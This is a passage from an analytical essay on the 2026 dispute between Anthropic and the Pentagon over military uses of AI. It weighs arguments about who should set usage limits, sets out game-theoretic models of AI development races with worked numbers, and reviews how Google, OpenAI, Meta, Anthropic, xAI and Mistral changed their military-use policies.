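Going public could weaken the foundation's control of OpenAI. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if the company, faced with a poor valuation because of its structure, asked the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement that left the foundation in control.

### Does a better company make the market worse?

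Critics of Anthropic's strategy object that even a careful developer adds to the competition. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* accepted that the money for safety research has to come from somewhere, but thought the result looked like "an accelerated race". Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Military sales raise a further worry about legitimacy, because once Anthropic began supplying defence agencies, an official could point out that even the developer best known for caution was willing to do the work.

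Anthropic replies that leaving would make things worse. It argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that democracies need to stay ahead of autocracies.

The reply is fairly convincing about what would happen if Anthropic left now, since the Pentagon replaced it within months. It is less convincing about the years in which Anthropic helped speed up the race. Every developer could also give the same reply, so it doesn't help in deciding which one to trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe companies that each act in presumed good faith but together move faster than any of them thinks wise.

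The better defence would be evidence that Anthropic's presence changed what its rivals do for the military, but the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's published red lines cover both uses Anthropic refused and add a third, which is what a race to the top should produce. Yet OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic's example may have raised the standard for suppliers' public statements but not for their contracts. Customers who want to reward restraint would therefore do better to ask each developer for its contract terms than to choose by reputation.

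## The view that the elected government, not the supplier, should set the limits

Rewarding the more careful developers makes sense only if developers should be limiting the military at all. Supporters of a third view think they should not, so they consider it a mistake to ask which company is responsible. In a January 2026 speech, quoted at length in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" for the Pentagon as truthful models used securely and "within the laws governing the activities of the department", a definition under which a supplier's own red lines are a defect in the product.

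Several advocates of this view would benefit if it prevailed. Hegseth and Michael want fewer limits on their own department. Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, which sells military technology, and Altman's company took on classified work after Anthropic refused the terms. Palantir's interest is mixed. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, appeared to side with the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*, but Fortune (2026) noted that losing Claude would force Palantir to rebuild its platform around other models. The view is also held by some critics of the administration who have nothing to sell, so its supporters' interests are not enough reason to dismiss it.

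### Who answers to voters

In February Michael told reporters that Congress writes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and that it "is not democratic" for one company to add its own policies on top (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*). *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Luckey as saying that defence companies which go beyond the law want a "corporatocracy". Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote that officials answer to voters for the use of force and that private contractors "do not" (Leamer, 2026).

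Altman partly agrees. He told OpenAI's staff that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*. But Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution. This pledge is the kind of limit Michael had called undemocratic, because it goes beyond what Congress has passed.

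David Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with Anthropic's red lines and calls the supply chain risk designation a "brazen abuse of power". But in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026), he argues that nobody elected Anthropic's leaders and that their successors could quietly drop the limits. He also thinks private limits take pressure off Congress, because voters would have learned less about the Pentagon's plans, and legislators would have had less reason to act, if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms. He cites the 1970s, when the exposure of domestic spying by the CIA and FBI led to a surveillance law in 1978.

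Gantt may be right about limits that companies and officials agree on in private. But in 2026 a company's public refusal brought the subject before Congress, and Gantt accepts that the standoff drew attention.

In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objects that declining a sale is not governing. He argues that democracy lets elected leaders make decisions about national security but doesn't oblige anyone to supply a product for every purpose on the government's terms. Gantt concedes that companies may legally set conditions, but he worries about firms with enough leverage to hold the government to them. This suggests that a refusal resembles regulation only when the supplier is hard to replace. Anthropic's terms constrained the military when, by Michael's account, the department had one such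 partner. They constrained it much less by May 2026, when he counted seven others.

Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. Supporters of government-set limits can answer that a majority that wants restrictions should elect people who will enact them.

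The legitimacy argument is strongest where Congress has acted, but the main limits on autonomous weapons are still in the department's own Directive 3000.09. Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because the military wants autonomous mine-hunting and interceptors in space. The demand for "any lawful use" did not come from Congress either. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, traces it to a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026, which told officials to put the term in all contracts within 180 days. An elected president appointed those officials, so the demand has some democratic authority, but less than a statute would have. Surveillance law also has gaps. Supporters reply that people should respond to slow legislation by pressing Congress rather than letting companies fill in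 for it. That is a reasonable long-term answer, but it leaves open who should set limits in the meantime.

Voters also need to know the terms they are judging. At the May hearing, Michael listed restrictions in Anthropic's contract. Senator Gary Peters, who sits on the subcommittee, pointed out that these had not been public and asked to see the contract. Michael promised to show it to him but said that non-disclosure agreements were an obstacle. If a senator with oversight of the programme had not seen the terms, voters could hardly hold anyone to account for them. Foreigners whom the military watches or attacks have no vote, and Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's rules out mass surveillance of them.

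This view is harder to defend when the government breaks the law. In April a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) asked Hegseth whether he would obey an order to seize ballots or voting machines. Hegseth called the question hypothetical, then said he had never received an illegal order and would not carry one out. People who want suppliers to keep their own limits want a safeguard in case officials break such assurances.

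Altman said OpenAI would switch its tool off if the government broke the rules, but not over a lawful decision the company disliked. In Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he adds that he trusts the government to do its best to follow the law. This policy still leaves a company to judge what is legal, which gives an unelected executive a good deal of power. Gantt argues that suppliers probably can't detect a breach on a classified network, and that courts would hesitate to stop a president's military use of AI. He is right that a contract clause is poor protection against a lawless government, but it could still help against a careless one, and a model trained to refuse can do so without a court order.

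### Whether a commander can depend on the tool

The reliability argument applies whether or not a government is elected, because any commander would worry about a tool that its maker could alter or withdraw.

Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of restrictions in Anthropic's contract and spent three months arguing over scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while its troops sleep, and he says Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, an incoming missile leaves 90 seconds to respond, and he says the company told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called his account "patently false". Even if his account is wrong, a department of three million people can't list every exception in advance, and nobody can consult a supplier in 90 seconds.

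He also claimed that after the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir how the military had used Claude and implied that Anthropic might withdraw it. Anthropic denied this too. According to Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon later told a court that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a war if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines.

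There is little evidence that Anthropic would have suddenly withdrawn its models. Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Wiblin, its contract also prevented it from cutting the military off suddenly. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he offered to help move the work to another provider without disruption.

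A customer can prevent unwanted changes to a model by freezing it. In the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*, Michael explains that the department froze Claude's code and blocked Anthropic's access, which removed any risk of a change during a battle. But a frozen model goes out of date, and Michael says in the same exchange that the leading model changes every few months.

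Refusals are the more serious problem, because a frozen model still refuses whatever its maker trained it to refuse. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before using them. Tests will find many refusals, but probably not all, since a war will produce requests that no tester thought of.

It is less clear how much Anthropic was still refusing. Michael told senators in May that its contract barred battlefield management, weapons development, directing interceptions and targeting an enemy's military infrastructure. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes only two exceptions to lawful use. Both accounts could be true, since Michael was describing the existing contract and Anthropic was describing the terms it wanted in a new one. If so, the restrictions he listed explain why he reopened the contract but not why the talks failed.

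The department also accepts some risk that other suppliers will withdraw. Wiblin notes that the government accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had found intolerable from Anthropic. In court, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasised trust and the prospect of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That judgement about one company's attitude doesn't show that suppliers in general should set no limits.

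The need for reliability can also be a reason for limits. Part of Anthropic's case against fully autonomous weapons is that current models are not reliable enough to run them, and a commander has as much reason to fear a weapon that attacks the wrong people as one that won't fire.

### Aircraft makers do not choose missions

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Anthropic's terms were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". Luckey made a more practical argument in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), saying that if every supplier adds its own conditions, planners will have to check each operation against a "patchwork" of company rules.

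The comparison with aircraft fits Anthropic's red line on target selection better than its ban on mass domestic surveillance. Aircraft makers don't choose targets, but they tell customers how fast and how heavily loaded an aeroplane can safely fly. A warning that a model isn't reliable enough to select targets is similar advice, although a manufacturer would normally let the customer decide whether to take the risk. Anthropic objects to mass domestic surveillance partly on moral grounds, so that ban comes closer to what Hegseth was complaining about.

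A language model also differs from a missile because it interprets requests in ordinary language, and its training affects which ones it carries out. Somebody has to decide what it will refuse, and training it to refuse nothing is also a decision. Michael accepts this. "We want guardrails," he said in February, as long as they suit military work. The dispute is over who designs them. With OpenAI, the supplier seems to, since it says it can change its safety stack at its own discretion, whereas Boeing has no comparable power over an aircraft it has delivered.

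Supporters can reply that the government should specify what a model must refuse to do, just as it sets specifications for other equipment. To do this, it would need its own means of controlling models that companies build.

### Decision sovereignty and replaceable models

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose one way for the government to set the limits. They define decision sovereignty as the state's ability to keep control of six things when it uses commercial AI: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, which version is running, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. Wei and Shu argue that having a person approve each strike isn't enough, because the supplier's model may already have determined which options that person sees.

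They identify five ways in which a supplier can gain control without seeking it. It can build restrictions into the model or its terms, change the model's behaviour through updates, gain bargaining power because it could withdraw, or hold information that the customer needs to understand a refusal. The fifth is that military staff may gradually adapt their practice to what the model permits.

Their remedy is to treat models as replaceable parts. Each model would produce analysis in a common format and could not issue commands. State-owned software would choose the model, apply the state's rules, send the result to a human reviewer and keep the records. Only an authorised person could act on the analysis. They suggest testing a military system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

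Wei and Shu present an argument and a design but no experiment. They withhold the internal methods of the "Energetic Paradigm", the framework behind the design, so outsiders can't evaluate how it would perform. Still, the Pentagon has adopted part of the idea. Michael said he would have wanted several providers even without the dispute. Replacing a model has proved slow, though. Some classified work still used Claude in September, after the six months Hegseth had allowed.

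Being able to replace a model also doesn't help the government overcome a refusal unless another model will do the task. State-owned software can block a model's answer but can't make it give one, so the government would need a more willing supplier or a model it can retrain itself. OpenAI's arrangement leaves the state with rather little sovereignty by Wei and Shu's definition, since the company keeps control of refusals and updates.

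Decision sovereignty settles who sets the limits but not what they should be. A government could control all six elements and still set no limits. Making suppliers easy to replace would also make it easier for the government to drop a cautious one.

### Choosing another supplier and punishing one

At most, these arguments show that the government has a right to buy elsewhere, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei wrote that it was the department's "prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision". A speaker in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* thought it perfectly reasonable for the Pentagon to reject usage restrictions, but said that "the punishment is the real question".

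Rosen points out that the department could have ended the contract or invited new bids. Instead it used a law about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not cooperate during the phase-out.

One argument for doing more than cancelling a contract is that the military was using Claude inside Palantir's software, so declining to buy from Anthropic directly would not have removed it. Swingle also told the court that the department had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that Congress requires agencies to consider less intrusive measures first. The department could, for instance, have required contractors to keep Claude out of particular systems. Luckey supported designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and would have gone further, while Altman called the designation "a very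 bad decision". An appeals court upheld it in September (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*).

Even if the designation is lawful, it weakens the Pentagon's argument. Michael told Senator Kelly that every other major AI company had accepted any lawful use, which he took as a sign that the terms were reasonable. Kelly asked how many had agreed after the department acted against Anthropic. "They were all after," Michael replied, though he denied that this had influenced them, except perhaps OpenAI. Companies that have just seen the government punish a competitor may accept terms they consider unreasonable.

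## What models of races predict

The timing of the other suppliers' agreements with the Pentagon fits the claim that competition erodes restraint, but one episode can't show that it must. Game theorists have studied the question more generally by modeling what each competitor would do given what it expects from the others. Their models mostly concern how fast companies develop AI, not what they sell to armed forces. Competition erodes restraint in most of these models, but in some, rivals that care only about profit hold back without any law forcing them to.

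### Cutting corners to win

Many later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

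Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for a race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

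| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row. Halving enmity in the five-team race with no information cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Extra teams make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

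More surprisingly, information raises the risk. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because a rival close behind could overtake it by dropping a few precautions. The resulting risk of disaster is 70%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. If this carries over to military sales, the Pentagon's wish for several interchangeable suppliers would lead each company to devote less to safety, because each would have more rivals.

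### When cooperation is rational

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. The explanation they found most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make selling an unsafe drug expensive. AI companies pay for less of the harm they cause. The researchers counted lost revenue from products a company refuses to build among the costs of responsible development. Their example was a facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties, and a military supplier faces a similar choice.

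They described the problem as a game in which two companies each either cooperate, by developing responsibly, or defect. Suppose a company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and its rival defects, *c* if it defects and its rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

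Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, one for each term: high trust (a large *p*), shared upside (a large *a*), low exposure (being let down does little harm, so *b* isn't too bad), low advantage (a small *c*) and shared downside (a small *d*).

With payoffs of *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, for instance, a company should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Reducing *c*, the reward for exploiting a cooperative rival, from 8 to 6 lowers that threshold to one half. If *c* rises to 12, no amount of trust is enough, and cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a fine.

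Askell and colleagues point out that a single round of this game is probably too pessimistic, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish one another. The game also leaves out some difficulties, since a company can defect without meaning to and rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

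The planned comparison found no difference in behaviour between the 60% and 90% groups. An exploratory analysis of 338 people found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. The link between race position and unsafe play was statistically significant in one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). Individuals playing for small stakes may behave differently from companies. Still, Askell and colleagues would expect the opponent effect, since trust falls when a rival defects.

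### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the 2013 model, the teams choose once and then wait for the result. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, which is always slower than a racing firm's capability grows. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Once it exceeds the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

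A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms care only about profit, and they discount future profits at rate *r*. If they also counted the harm to society, restraint would be easier to sustain.

When both firms race, they go at full speed forever. When they pace and are level with each other at the safety threshold, both advance at speed *g* and run no risk. If they are level but above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless it is too far behind. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait.

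The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ*, meaning that the rate of disaster is the same however far above the threshold the leading firm is. For two firms starting level on the threshold, the value of each course, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is

racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Racing makes profits grow faster, at *α* − *β* instead of *g*(*α* − *β*). But the hazard works like an extra discount rate, because the profits could end at any time.

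If *r* = 0.3, *α* − *β* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, all per year, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years if the hazard *λ* is 0.05 and 3.3 if it is 0.2, and the two are equal at *λ* = 0.1. At *λ* = 0.05, racing is more profitable for both firms even though ten years of it carries a 39% chance of disaster.

### Why both firms can prefer restraint and still race

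At *λ* = 0.2 both firms would be better off if both paced, but each controls only its own speed. Suppose the leading firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing from 1 to *g*, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth in its own profits and avoids the hazard *λ* for as long as it stays ahead. Slowing alone therefore benefits the leader only if *λ* is greater than (1 − *g*)*α*.

If both slow down, each also suffers less from the other's progress, so each gives up only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Pacing becomes possible when the hazard reaches this smaller figure, and mutual racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. The table continues the example with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.25.

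| Hazard *λ* | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

At *λ* = 0.2, the firms may end up in either equilibrium, depending on what they expect of each other. They can get stuck in a race that both dislike over a range of hazards (1 − *g*)*β* wide, which grows with the damage a rival's progress does.

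The threat that both firms will race forever if either speeds up can keep them both pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard is not above the second cutoff. The firms don't need a written agreement, which is useful because, as Felstead points out, fear of antitrust action may deter competitors from making one even when it would plainly improve safety.

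Faster safety research helps as well. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 0.1 to 0.04, which makes pacing possible even at a hazard of 0.05. Starting late can prevent a pause. At *λ* = 0.2 in the example, two level firms will pause only if they are less than about 0.8 years of full-speed work beyond the threshold, because past that point they lose more by waiting for safety to catch up than they gain.

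These numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, but in reality nobody knows it and executives disagree about it. A company that estimates the hazard at 0.05 will race in conditions where one that estimates it at 0.2 would be willing to pace. The model also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, although the companies fund much of that research.

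### Hidden progress and mistrust

Developers often use AI models internally before releasing them. In an extension of their race model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new AI model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to rivals only after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then race for *L* years before its rival responds, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that the rival can't later close.

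Between the two cutoffs, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. By the formula, the firms in the example can tolerate a lag of about 4.6 years when *λ* is 0.2, but only about four months when *λ* is 0.11, just above the first cutoff. Pacing is then barely better than racing, so even a small secret lead is worth taking. Below the first cutoff no lag is short enough, and above the second the firms can pace however long the lag is.

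Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal research. The access that Amodei and Altman agreed to in September 2026 might shorten it, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators see.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart, also examines trust. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and at high levels, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. This may help explain why neither Hassabis nor Amodei paused, although both said in January 2026 that they would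 favour a pause if every rival joined.

These findings are compatible with the result that information makes a race more dangerous, because they concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how capable their rivals are, and thus how close the race is, but have no later chance to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has maintained its restraint, and can react. Publishing military suppliers' contract terms would give information about their conduct, so it is more likely to support restraint than publishing test scores.

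### When one company acts alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint achieves when others don't join it. In its model, three companies compete for a commercial prize during very rapid AI progress. If all three race, each puts half of its computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from a published scenario. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would cut research to almost nothing and the risk to 6%. If only one company cuts its research that far, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Acting alone achieves 27% of what the common rule does, and milder restraint achieves 28% to 30%. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed inputs, but one company's restraint does reduce the danger in this model.

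When the leading company slows its research, nobody has its next model until a rival catches up. Refusing a military contract may achieve much more than this, or nothing, depending on whether a competitor already has a model that can do the task, which need not be the best one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the military wants to use a model for 24 months in a way that the developer considers harmful, and that the developer's model would cause one unit of harm a month.

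| What happens | Months of use | Harm per month | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer signs | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| It refuses and nobody can replace it | 0 | – | 0 |
| It refuses and an equal substitute starts at once | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| It refuses and an equal substitute starts after 6 months | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| It refuses and a less reliable substitute starts after 6 months | 18 | 1.5 | 27 |

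If a developer refuses to supply a model and the military switches to an equal one, the refusal prevents only the harm that would have occurred during the delay. If the replacement is less reliable, refusing can increase the harm, although commanders might use the replacement less.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's case for taking the contract and keeping technical control. If a safety stack prevented a fifth of the harm, signing would lead to 19.2 units. That is better than refusing and being replaced at once, but slightly worse than refusing and causing a six-month delay.

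The number of capable suppliers matters for the same reason. Suppose each of the others has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the rest. With one other supplier, a company's refusal blocks the use half the time. With seven others, the number Michael counted in May 2026, a refusal blocks it less than 1% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, since one company's refusal can encourage its rivals to refuse too, or deter them if they see it punished.

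Suppliers could avoid the problem by all refusing the same use, but the conditions for cooperation are poor. A company that refuses alone risks punishment, and one that abandons a joint refusal wins the contract. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when the risk is high enough because a disaster would end their own profits. But a wrongful air strike or a surveillance programme mostly harms people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so the harm can be very large without giving suppliers a financial reason to stop. Liability or a strong reaction from civilian customers would give them one.

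The race models are weaker evidence about whether some developers deserve more trust than others, because the competitors in them mostly have the same preferences. The "crazy type" in *Racing to Ruin* is an exception, but it is more reckless than its rival. Askell and colleagues treated companies as purely profit-driven to study a worst case, though they did not believe this was true and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A company whose leaders or staff will not take part in a particular use may refuse even when they are certain a competitor will step in. Game theory can't identify such a company in advance, so the evidence has to come from how each company has behaved under pressure.

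## Have the companies kept their promises under pressure?

In most of the known changes, the companies withdrew a promise before having to act on it, rather than breaking it while it was still in force. Publishing a new rule is more honest than quietly ignoring an old one, but anyone who relied on the old rule loses its protection either way.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a timeline of each company's military work. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of the entries rely on press reports that the companies dispute. The entries on published policies and announced contracts are more reliable.

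### Google and the weapons pledge

When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, the terms of the sale barred military and surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology. Three years later Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, supplying software that detected and tracked objects in drone footage. The contract was worth less than $10 million, but people inside the company saw it as a way into larger defence work.

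In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, demanding that the company leave Maven and promise never to build warfare technology. At least a dozen resigned. Google announced it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. It also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying the work might conflict with its new AI principles. Google lost little by leaving Maven. JEDI was worth much more, though Google gave up only a chance of winning it.

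The principles Google published in 2018 listed weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms among the "applications we will not pursue". This was less than the protesters had asked for, because it allowed other military work. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were all awarded places on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google could therefore build a large defence business without changing the pledge, which makes it less impressive that the pledge lasted until 2025.

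On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole section. Explaining the decision for Google, Hassabis and Manyika cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and the need for democracies to lead. Both reasons concern competition between countries rather than companies. The evidence of commercial pressure is circumstantial: by then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to defence work, and Google had cloud contracts to protect.

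In 2018 Google said it would not build weapons. It now says it supports a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The new wording is consistent with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which also leaves "appropriate" undefined, so Google could probably keep this commitment while supplying a model for an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon had approved.

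Staff protest also appears to have become a weaker check on military sales. Google dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over Nimbus. In April 2026 about 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, urged Pichai not to deepen the company's work with the Pentagon, and by 1 May Google had agreed to put Gemini on classified networks. But the 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the Maven letter, so the protest may have failed because it was smaller.

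### How the other developers opened their models to the military

The table sets each company's earlier position beside what it has said since.

| Company | Earlier position | Change | Limits it has stated since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons; no surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Deleted both, February 2025 | Supports a "consensus" on domestic mass surveillance and on human oversight of autonomous weapons |
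| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | Deleted the ban, January 2024 | At first, no use of its tools to "develop or use weapons"; three red lines since February 2026 |
| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage use of Llama | Exempted US agencies, their contractors and four allies, November 2024 | Users must follow international law and act "ethically" |
| Anthropic | General ban on military applications, by the institute's account | Palantir partnership, November 2024; Claude Gov, June 2025 | No mass domestic surveillance; no fully autonomous weapons |
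| xAI | No ban to reverse | Began selling to government, July 2025 | Has stressed what its models can do for troops, not limits |

OpenAI quietly dropped its ban on all military use at about the time it was starting work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools, which the ban might have ruled out. It kept a rule on weapons, but in December 2024 it agreed to supply AI to Anduril, a weapons maker, for systems that defend American and allied forces against drones. OpenAI has since justified its military work by pointing to adversaries that are adding AI to their own forces. Competition may also have influenced the company, but it can't have been copying Meta, Anthropic or Google, because they changed course later.

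Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama for most users but made an exception for favoured governments. The first version, on 4 November 2024, covered the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. It described this as a patriotic duty. Meta and Anduril have since worked on headsets for soldiers, which they plan to let soldiers use to order drone strikes by voice and eye movement. The chain of command would still have to approve any strike the system recommended. Meta has no good way to enforce its condition that governments use Llama ethically, because a military can download the model and run it on its own machines.

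Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir in the same week as Meta's exception. In June 2025 it launched Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that "refuse less" when given classified material. This changed the model itself, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic announced it. To reconcile this with its public usage policy, the company keeps a separate list of exceptions, and it added its two red lines to that list in March 2026.

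If the Pentagon's Emil Michael correctly described the earlier contract to senators, Anthropic started with a longer list of limits and gave up most of them before refusing to give up those red lines. The company says it does military work because democracies need to defend themselves against autocracies. It acted on this by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which by its own figures meant giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue. However, that decision was also likely to please Washington.

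xAI shows why counting broken promises is a poor way to rank suppliers. It sought government work from the start and offered Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each over 18 months. A price that low only makes sense as a bid for position, so it is fairly direct evidence of competition for government business. xAI has broken no pledge against military use because it had made none. The index's main text describes xAI as committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but its evidence sheet attributes those words to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

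The French developer Mistral is more explicit than xAI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business" and suggested that the company's smaller models could be used in drones and autonomous weapons. Mistral has been consistent, but it fails the test of setting limits on what it sells.

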